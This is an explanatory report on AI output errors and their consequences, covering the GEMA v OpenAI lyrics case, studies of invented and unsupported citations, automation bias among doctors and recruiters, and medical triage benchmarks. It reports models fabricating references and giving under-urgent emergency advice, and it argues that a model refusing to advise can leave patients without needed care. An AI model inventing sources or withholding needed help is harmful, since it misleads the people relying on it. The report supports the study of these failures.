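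Experts who expect plagiarism may see it too readily. In four cases, the original authors lowered the experts' score by at least two points on a five-point scale, and the confirmed 24% figure already reflects those corrections. But the experts did not search human-written proposals in the same way, so the study can't show whether people borrow less.

### GEMA v OpenAI

In November 2025, the Regional Court of Munich I largely upheld a copyright claim against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songwriters. GEMA, the German music rights organisation that brought the case, argued that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of them word for word when users made simple requests, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025).

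Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* that the court found that both memorising the lyrics in the model and reproducing them in an answer were acts of copying. An exception for text and data mining covered the copies OpenAI made while preparing its training data, but not training the model itself.

The court also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the answers. According to Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*, the court reasoned that the prompts were simple, while OpenAI had chosen the training data and was responsible for the model's design. This argument would be weaker if a user had worked hard to get around the provider's safeguards.

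According to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany, and the case is pending at the Higher Regional Court. If the ruling on storage stands, an output filter won't be enough to comply, because the lyrics would still be in the model. The court dismissed a separate claim that OpenAI had violated personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to the wrong people.

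Evidence of copied output has also mattered in the United States. Ahmed and colleagues describe two cases in which judges held that training a language model can be fair use, a defence to copyright infringement. In both cases, the judges noted that the plaintiffs had not brought convincing evidence that the models could output copies of their works.

### The same passage in a draft, a thesis and a publication

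Plagiarism is a failure to give credit, while copyright mostly concerns permission to use someone's wording. A copied magazine paragraph can therefore be harmless in one setting, misconduct in another and unlawful in a third. The details vary between universities and countries, but the usual position is roughly this:

| Setting | Copied word for word, no credit | Quoted with credit | Idea reworded, no credit |
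|---|---|---|---|
| Private draft | Little harm if it stays private | Little harm | Little harm if it stays private |
| Thesis | Plagiarism | Normal practice for short passages | Plagiarism |
| Commercial publication | Plagiarism, and often copyright infringement | May still need the owner's permission | Plagiarism, but rarely infringement |

A filter that blocks only exact matches would remove much of a commercial publisher's legal risk. It would help a student far less, because a student can fail a degree for a paraphrase that the filter let through. The harm also becomes harder to undo at each step from private draft to publication. The writer can delete a paragraph from a draft, but a publisher may have to withdraw thousands of copies.

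### Why citations come apart from claims

Readers can detect an invented reference by searching for it and finding nothing. A real source that doesn't support the claim is harder to spot, because they have to open it and compare it with the claim. A true claim without a source may do no harm in conversation, but an auditor or a journalist can't use it until someone has found the evidence.

When a model writes references from memory, it predicts what a reference on the topic would look like. Common surnames, a plausible title and a suitable journal are easy to predict, even if no such paper exists. Web search supplies real pages, but the model still has to match each sentence to the right page. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) cites work by van Dort and Heuss, who found that, in a model that used retrieval, the decision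 to attach a citation was separable from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement.

### Invented references and wrong details

In November 2025, the headline of Tech.co's *Study* (2025) announced that ChatGPT fabricates references more than half the time. The underlying paper gives a much lower figure for fabrication. Linardon (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, describes an experiment in which GPT-4o wrote six short literature reviews on three mental disorders. The researchers looked up all 176 references in academic databases:

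| Result | References | Share of all 176 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented | 35 | 20% |
| Real, but with errors | 64 | 36% |
| Real and correct | 77 | 44% |

The headline combined the first two rows, which add up to 56%. The paper's abstract rounds that total up to "nearly two-thirds". Many of the errors in real references were wrong volume numbers, page numbers or DOIs (the permanent codes that identify papers online). Readers can usually still find a real paper by searching for its title if the page number is wrong, but they can't find an invented paper.

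GPT-4o invented 6% of the references it gave on major depression, which has a large literature, compared with 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder. In a specialised review of digital treatments for binge eating, it invented 11 of 24 references. A test on a popular topic would therefore underestimate the risk for a specialist. A working DOI does not show that a reference is real, because 21 of the 33 DOIs on invented references led to real but unrelated papers.

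AI systems can also invent web links. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested links from ten systems, most of them from 2025 or earlier. Between 5% and 18% of the links did not open, depending on the system. The researchers counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. By this measure, 3% to 13% of links were invented, though some of these may have been real pages that the archive never saved.

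Some broken links once worked and others were invented by the model, and separating the two helps to find the cause. For OpenAI's deep research agent, which runs many searches and writes a long report, about two-thirds of the broken links had once worked. For four other OpenAI models, every broken link appeared to be invented. A fresher search index might fix the agent's outdated links, but it would not stop a model from inventing links.

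Rao and colleagues also gave three models a tool for checking links before they finished their answers. The share of links that did not open fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because a site blocked automated visits. When the researchers opened a sample of these in a real browser, 89% were live or merely blocked.

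Newer tools seem to invent fewer references. In the summer of 2026, Al Kalbani and colleagues tested tools based on models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on the literature about the Spanish plume, a weather pattern that can bring severe storms to western Europe. They found no invented articles in the five searches they scored or in three written reviews. Google's NotebookLM reported one non-existent article in a search that they excluded because it had used the study's answer key. Two search reports also gave real articles the wrong titles. Invented references are still a practical problem. They have already appeared in court filings, and *Fabricated citations*, from beSpacific, documents them in published biomedical papers.

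### Real sources that do not support the claim

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents SourceCheckup, a system that tests whether cited sources support medical answers. It splits each answer into separate statements, and a language model compares each one with the sources. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* describes an early version of the study, which covered five models, 1,200 questions and more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. The checking model agreed with the consensus of a group of doctors more often than the doctors agreed with each other.

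The published study covered seven models and, according to Al Kalbani and colleagues, found that 50% to 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. The percentages for whole answers are higher partly because a single unsupported statement keeps an answer from being fully supported. If each statement has a 10% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, about 65% of ten-statement answers will contain at least one.

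In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) ran a similar audit of 14 models acting as research agents. They drew on 130 research questions, collected the citations from each report, and used a language model to compare the claims with the cited pages. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. A reader who clicks on a few links and skims the pages would therefore greatly overestimate how well they support the claims.

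When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as web searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suspect that models mix up facts when combining many sources. A user who asks for a more thorough report may get one with less reliable citations.

The scoring probably made the agents look somewhat worse than they were. If a citation came at the end of a passage, the researchers applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, including any it wasn't meant to support. They also counted a claim as unsupported when the checking model's verdict was uncertain.

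Other audits have found much lower rates. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey, reports a study by Xu and colleagues that classified about 11% of 98,020 claims as insufficiently supported. The choice of checker alone can explain such a difference. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search, checked the same 2,000 claims in two ways. MiniCheck, a fact-checking program, classified 28.8% as unsupported, while a language model classified 11.0% as unsupported. Both rejected 8.7% of the claims, and at least one rejected 31.1%. Answers about finance had the highest rate under both methods, so such audits may be better at finding a system's weak areas than at giving a single error rate.

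### Claims without a source

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and reran 1,000 of the prompts under controlled conditions. Only 1% to 2% of the cited links were invented. But for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims matched a page that the system had found but not cited. This is both a sourcing fault and a form of plagiarism, because readers are not shown the evidence for these claims and the pages' writers get no credit.

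Another 15% to 20% of claims matched none of the pages the systems had found. Some may be true statements that the model learned in training, but unmatched claims were less accurate on average. For ChatGPT, they scored 2.84 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims that the adjacent citation supported. A missing source is therefore weak evidence of an error.

### When the source is real and the claim is still wrong

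Even a supported claim may not be good enough for its purpose. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, distinguishes whether a source exists and whether it supports the claim from whether it is adequate for the user's purpose. For example, a patient's blog might support a sentence about a side effect, but a doctor should not change a prescription because of it.

In the reviews of the Spanish plume, all three tools correctly identified the 18 articles that discuss the plume in depth, but they also put 40% to 79% of the 84 that only mention it in passing in the same category. A reader would conclude that far more research on the plume exists than does. NotebookLM attributed one quotation to a published article when it came from a referee's comment on the manuscript. One review described the plume as a warm, moist layer, although the original definition is warm,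 dry air above a moist layer. Several of the articles make the same mistake, so checking the claim against those articles would not have caught it.

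## When do people catch an error before acting on it?

The person who reads a faulty output is often the last safeguard against it. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, weakens that safeguard. Researchers first described it in aviation. According to Bengio and colleagues, users of automated systems both follow wrong advice and overlook problems that the system fails to flag. The strength of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether users are accountable for the result.

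### Knowledge of the subject

Readers can recognise an error only if they know, or can work out, something that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

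| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestions were right, so an employer who looked only at those cases would see little reason to pay for experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists did much better than the other two groups but still got more than half of the images wrong. The AI was simulated, so the exact percentages may not carry over to a real product.

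### The cost of checking

A tool saves little time if checking its output takes as long as doing the work. Someone who knows both languages can check a translated sentence in seconds. Someone checking a summary of a 40-page contract would have to read the contract to be sure the summary leaves out nothing important.

Suppose a check takes 3 minutes and always finds the error, and a reader who acts on an error spends an hour repairing the damage. If 10% of outputs are wrong, each check saves 6 minutes of repairs on average, so it is worth doing. If 2% are wrong, it saves only 1.2 minutes, and a reader who cares only about their own time will stop checking. When the error would harm a patient or a customer, a careless reader may not count that harm at all.

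Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels they were told came from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong labels if a correction took a little extra effort, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. Even when checking is easy, people don't always do it. Looking up a court case takes minutes, but lawyers have still cited invented ones in filings.

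### Time pressure and fluent wording

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested how time pressure affected medical experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, the advice led them to change their minds about whether a sample was above or below a 25% threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 cases and abandoned a correct judgment in 38. They abandoned correct judgments at about the same rate, 7% of assessments, with or without time pressure, but their estimates were further off when they had to hurry. With so few cases, the difference in severity is only suggestive.

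Fluent wording may also make errors harder to catch. People who speak confidently put their reputation at risk, so their confidence is some evidence that they are right. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) argues that a model's confident tone carries no such risk, yet readers still treat it as a sign of trustworthiness. Some of the trainee doctors interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* described fluent answers as persuasive. However, *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that directly tested whether fluency increases automation bias.

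### Why a more accurate tool can lower vigilance

Suppose a tool is wrong 10% of the time and its users catch 90% of the errors. The developer then cuts the error rate to 2%, and the users, who now rarely find anything, catch only 40%:

| | Old tool | New tool |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per 1,000 outputs | 100 | 20 |
| Share of errors caught | 90% | 40% |
| Errors caught | 90 | 8 |
| Errors not caught | 10 | 12 |

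Uncaught errors rise from 1.0% to 1.2% of outputs, even though the new tool makes 80% fewer errors, because users catch a smaller share of them. A manager who assumed that users would still catch 90% of errors would expect only 0.2% of outputs to contain an uncaught error. The new tool is safer than the old one only if users catch more than half of its errors.

There are good reasons to expect people to check a tool less as it becomes more accurate. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models a recruiter who can either follow a tool or make an effort and be certain of the right answer. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter and making the effort subtracts 0.1. If the tool is 85% likely to be right, the recruiter makes the effort and is always correct. If it is 95% likely to be right, following it is worth more to the recruiter (0.95) than making the effort (0.9), so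 the team is wrong 5% of the time. The recruiter is better off with the more accurate tool, but the employer gets worse decisions. Accuracy returns to its earlier level only as the tool approaches perfection.

Dell'Acqua then hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each and judge the applicants' mathematical ability, for which he had test results. The recruiters knew whether they had a perfect tool, a good one, a weaker one or none. Those with better tools spent less time on each résumé and were less accurate than those with the weaker tool, an effect driven by the more experienced recruiters.

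People also tend to miss things that are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. Taking a majority vote of seven students made this slightly worse, because a vote usually repeats an error that most people make. The students had no AI advice, but someone looking for a few wrong AI answers among many right ones has a similar task. A second reviewer may therefore add less protection than a deployer expects.

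The number of outputs can grow as well. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency whose harmful approvals rise by half because AI tools triple the number of applications while better screening only halves its error rate. The paper also cites a model by Bastani and Cachon in which paying supervisors to stay vigilant costs more as the AI becomes more accurate.

Better tools don't always make the team worse. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), online participants judged whether statements were true. They made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction, but this only slightly affected the quality of their own judgment, and they did better with the predictions than without them. The outcome probably depends on how much the person knows that the tool doesn't. In Dell'Acqua's model, the recruiter's effort guarantees a correct decision,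 so slacking does a lot of harm. It does less harm when a person working hard is still less accurate than the tool.

### When the public asks a chatbot about symptoms

The examples so far concern people who must judge an output. Chatbot users also supply the information the model has about their problem, and they have to pick an answer out of a conversation. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this whole exchange in a preregistered trial, for which they published the design and analysis plan in advance.

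Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about patients with everyday complaints and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant medical conditions. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, as a control, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service website. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group.

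The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. They counted a response as correctly identifying conditions if it named at least one on the doctors' list.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned one while talking to a participant | Chose the right level of care, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

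Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often and was significantly better at naming a relevant condition, with 1.76 times the odds of doing so. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

On average, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they had the full scenario, but only 69% of the time in conversation, partly because users left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user added more symptoms later.

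The other loss, from 69% to less than 34.5%, happened between the conversation and the participant's final answer. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they chose only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the model's suggestions. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

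Some of the models' replies were also wrong or inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. A few users noticed mistakes and steered the conversation away from them, and one deliberately withheld information to test the model's answer.

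Tests without real users would have missed much of this. The models sometimes scored above 80% on medical licensing exam questions about conditions for which participants using them scored below 20%. When a language model played the patient in place of the participants, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores didn't predict which scenarios real people would find difficult.

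The data come from August to October 2024, and all three models are now several generations old. Newer models may well give better advice on the level of care, where even GPT-4o was wrong about a third of the time. More medical knowledge would help less with identifying the condition, because the old models nearly always named a relevant one when given the full scenario. To improve that result, a newer chatbot would need to get more information from its users and make its best answer stand out. The participants were also imagining an illness, so the trial measured potential harm and can't show what frightened patients would do.

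### Doctors given faulty advice

Professionals can also be misled, even after training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 participating doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

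Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice that was faulty in half the cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the faulty advice didn't affect the other cases, scores on the faulty ones dropped by about 28 points. About 70% of participants in each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

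The trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better on their own. The error rate was also far higher than a hospital would likely tolerate. If rare errors are harder to catch, doctors might miss a larger share of them in practice.

### Biased hiring recommendations

People can also pass on an AI's bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose three of five job applicants to interview in each of several scenarios. Four of the five were about equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. Participants had four minutes per scenario and saw either no recommendations or recommendations from a simulated AI with a particular level of racial bias.

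Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* reports that, without AI, participants chose mostly white applicants for high-status jobs 49.3% of the time. This rose to 90.4% with an AI that recommended only white applicants. When the AI recommended only non-white applicants, participants chose mostly non-white applicants 90.7% of the time. Participants followed milder bias almost exactly, favouring white applicants for high-status jobs 75% of the time when the AI did so about 74% of the time.

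Participants who rated the recommendations as poor could still be swayed by them, and experience in hiring made no clear difference. However, the study's design gave them little reason to disagree. The applicants were equally qualified, so each recommendation was defensible, and participants faced no penalty for following it. Each participant made only four decisions, too few for a pattern to stand out. The participants were also members of the public, and professional recruiters might behave differently.

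### Rejecting correct advice

People can also be too sceptical. In the improved tool example, 980 of every 1,000 outputs are correct. If users wrongly reject just 2% of those, they lose about 20 correct outputs, compared with the 12 errors they let through. Which is worse depends on what the rejected outputs would have been worth.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared US military cadets at West Point with 1,592 members of the public. The public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice, but these rates are shares of all trials, so that difference partly reflects how often the advice was correct.

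Agarwal and colleagues found the same tendency among their fact-checkers. When the AI was confident, the fact-checkers would have been more accurate if they had followed it. They gave about the right weight to the AI's prediction but too much to their own opinion. At least 7.7% of their wrong answers came from combining the two badly.

Doctors also fail to use correct advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found that doctors with access to a language model did only marginally better than doctors without it, and that the model alone beat both groups. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a more encouraging 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI help improved doctors' diagnoses, though doctors using AI were still not clearly better than the AI alone.

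Evidence from real clinics is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a statistical test found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help and those of doctors who did not. This is evidence that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot's output wholesale, but it doesn't show whether they would have caught a serious error.

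### What makes review work

Showing people evidence helps them catch errors if it makes checking an output easier than redoing the task. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which summarises earlier experiments, reports that explanations reduce over-reliance under this condition but can otherwise increase it. A sentence quoted from a patient's record is easy to compare with the record, whereas a paragraph of plausible reasoning may only make a wrong answer more convincing. *AI Consilium* describes a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made doctors more likely to agree with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors.

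Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer also reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. It gives them something to compare the answer with. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors improved whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, so deciding first need not make the tool less useful. But it loses most of the time the AI would save, so it suits a diagnosis better than a routine email. It is also only a partial remedy, since the tumour-cell experts made their own estimates first and still abandoned 38 correct judgments.

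Warnings can work if they single out doubtful cases. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 doctors trained in AI. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. Half also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light based on the average judgment of three other models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

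The benefit may be smaller for errors that models make on their own. Other models can often spot a mistake that a researcher has inserted, but different models tend to make some of the same mistakes, as Wind and colleagues found in radiology. In those cases the light could be green despite the error.

An organisation can also choose which cases people review. In the fact-checking experiment, the best policy was to let the AI decide when it was confident and give people the uncertain cases. Showing people the AI's prediction on those cases added almost nothing. The August 2026 version of the paper estimates that, with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, the best division of work would be negligibly better than leaving every decision to the AI. This result depends on the AI's confidence being well calibrated and on all mistakes counting equally. Neither condition held in the radiology test, where models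 were often confident in their most dangerous errors.

Reviewers need practice at finding errors, and planted examples can provide it. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people on a platform for labelling medical images, where 20% of the cells to be labelled were cancerous. Participants also labelled images with known answers and received feedback on them. When the researchers increased the share of cancerous cells in these feedback images from 20% to 50%, participants missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images but raised more false alarms.

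The researchers also reduced misses without changing the feedback, by asking people for a probability instead of a yes or no and using the known images to correct their tendency to guess too low. Groups of nine then missed about 9% of cancerous cells, with a false alarm rate of only about 3%. Groups that answered yes or no missed 28%.

Planted errors also let a deployer measure what share of errors its reviewers catch. If they catch 20 of 50, the estimated catch rate is 40%, though with so few examples the true rate could easily be anywhere from 28% to 54%. To find out how many natural errors get through, someone has to recheck a random sample of approved outputs, ideally without seeing the first reviewer's decision. Small samples can be falsely reassuring. If 1.2% of approved outputs are wrong, a sample of 100 has a 30% chance of containing no errors. The auditor would need to check about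 250 to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

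## How much harm can errors do in medicine?

Errors in medical advice can lead to anything from a needless blood test to a missed emergency. The harm an error can do depends on the task, who reads the answer, and whether a professional will see the patient in time to correct it. Almost all the evidence concerns potential harm. Researchers give models written cases, and doctors judge what could happen to a patient who followed the answers.

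### Advice to doctors

When primary care doctors are unsure about a patient, they can send a written question to a specialist. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) turned 100 such questions from Stanford Health Care into a test of AI advice called NOHARM. They altered identifying details but kept the substance of each case. The July 2026 version has ten cases from each of ten specialties. Each case also comes in ten variants with changes that shouldn't affect the advice, such as an extra item in the medical history, for 1,100 tasks in all.

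A consultation rarely has a single right answer, so for each case the researchers had eight language models suggest good and bad actions, including tests, drugs, referrals and things to tell the patient. Merging duplicates left 4,249 actions, or about 42 per case. Three doctors independently rated every action.

The doctors used a nine-point scale that combines two older tools. The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method asks experts whether the expected benefits of an action outweigh its expected harm. The World Health Organization's definitions sort harm by severity, and their severe category covers such things as major lasting damage and injuries that need life-saving treatment. On the combined scale, the distance from the midpoint gives the severity of an error and the direction gives its type:

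| Rating | Doctors' view of the action | Possible error | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | The model should recommend it | Omission | Severe |
| 8 | The model should recommend it | Omission | Moderate |
| 7 | The model should recommend it | Omission | Mild |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | None | None |
| 3 | The model should not recommend it | Commission | Mild |
| 2 | The model should not recommend it | Commission | Moderate |
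| 1 | The model should not recommend it | Commission | Severe |

The researchers counted an error as severe only if all three doctors rated it severe, and otherwise moved it down a level. In the overall score, one severe error weighs as much as three moderate ones or 24 mild ones. The researchers chose these weights because the resulting rankings were stable, not to estimate how much worse a severe injury is for a patient.

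In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had reacted badly to an infusion of an immunotherapy drug but wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5's advice to her doctor was to hold the next dose and refer her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro's advice was to go ahead with a slower infusion, preventive medication and close monitoring. Gemini's advice is dangerous, but the precautions make it look careful, and a busy doctor might accept it.

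Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test. Reviewers probably find omissions harder to catch than bad recommendations, because nothing in the answer points to what is missing.

The percentages would overstate injuries even if doctors followed the advice exactly, because a missed test doesn't always hurt anyone. The grading was also strict, because the language model that compared each answer with the doctors' ratings often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. Many omissions were about counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might have arranged without being told.

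Clinical tools, which search medical literature or guidelines before they answer, had lower rates of severe harm than general-purpose models and were less sensitive to irrelevant changes in a case. Part of this advantage may come from built-in instructions, because general-purpose models did best when prompted for a complete plan, while many of the clinical tools did better without that prompt. However, Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Vishwanath and colleagues in which general-purpose models beat specialised clinical tools on other medical benchmarks. A hospital therefore can't assume that a clinical tool is safer without testing both kinds of model on its own questions.

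Having a second model review the advice sometimes helped, but the gains depended on a strong model doing the final review. A model from another company reviewed answers better than the model that wrote them.

### Why refusing to advise is not always safe

A system that never recommends anything can still harm patients by leaving out the care they need. In the December 2025 version of NOHARM, a baseline that offered only reassurance made 29 severe errors across the 100 cases, while the best models made 12 to 15. The July version scores answers differently, and in it doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than any model tested.

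This baseline also shows how much the rates depend on the choice of cases. Because doing nothing omits every necessary action, the baseline implies that only about 37 of the 100 cases contained an action that all three doctors considered vital. If all of the worst system's severe errors were omissions, it left out a vital action in about two-thirds of those cases. The same system would have a much lower rate on routine cases, which contain fewer vital actions.

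Declining to answer differs from false reassurance, though, because its safety depends on whether someone else will answer in time. If a system tells a doctor to ask a cardiologist, who replies the next day, the patient loses very little. If the reply takes four months, the patient may be little better off than without the system. Someone alone at night with chest pain is worse off still if a chatbot declines to discuss symptoms and doesn't mention emergency services.

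### Advice to the public about emergencies

*CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of US adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional. When members of the public use a chatbot for triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care, no doctor reads the answer first.

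OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) tested it within days, using 30 scenarios. Each scenario had one version with only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as laboratory results and vital signs. Each of these 60 versions had 16 variants, for a total of 960 responses. The variants differed in the patient's race and gender, whether someone had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as having no insurance.

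ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency. For half of the vignettes, the doctors who set the answers accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The other half had a single right answer:

| Right answer | Vignettes | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
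| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The widely reported finding that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies comes from the last row. All 64 responses came from four vignettes based on only two scenarios: an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. The supplement gives separate results for each scenario. It also covers four textbook emergencies that the researchers added after a reviewer questioned the small sample.

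| Emergency | Responses | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 32 | 28 (87.5%) |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 32 | 5 (15.6%) |
| Stroke | 32 | 0 |
| Anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) | 32 | 0 |
| Bacterial meningitis | 32 | 0 |
| Aortic dissection (a tear in the main artery) | 32 | 0 |

Across all six, the rate is 33 out of 192, or 17%. That isn't a good estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses real emergencies either, because it depends on which conditions the researchers chose. The rate would have been 88% for asthma alone and zero for strokes alone. The 16 variants don't help much, because most of the variations hardly changed the answers, as one of the paper's reviewers pointed out, so the study didn't really amount to 960 separate tests.

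The errors are still worrying. In the asthma case, a patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times, and one version included test results that the researchers read as signs of approaching respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health mentioned the danger but described the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring, and often advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In some ketoacidosis responses, it correctly diagnosed the condition but called it early or mild and gave the same advice. Under the guidelines the researchers used, even mild ketoacidosis needs emergency care.

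All five ketoacidosis errors occurred when the model had laboratory results. Some of the values were normal, and the model's explanations cited them as reassuring. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the model recognises emergencies with unmistakable signs but struggles when the danger depends on how the illness will progress. Their results fit this explanation, but two conditions of one kind and four of the other are too few to establish it.

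### How the answer format changes the result

The test required a single letter and told the model not to ask questions, which is unlike an ordinary chat. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the basic version of all 60 vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They varied the wording and the form of the answer. These are their results for the four emergency vignettes:

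| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with explanation and confidence | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 21% |

Two language models converted the free-text answers to the four-level scale. Every answer they marked as not urgent enough fell into the 24-to-48-hour category. Many of these answers told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if their glucose was high or they couldn't measure it, but the scale has no level for that advice. A doctor who reviewed a sample of answers rated 20 of 23 as safe and did not agree with the original study that the asthma patient needed emergency care.

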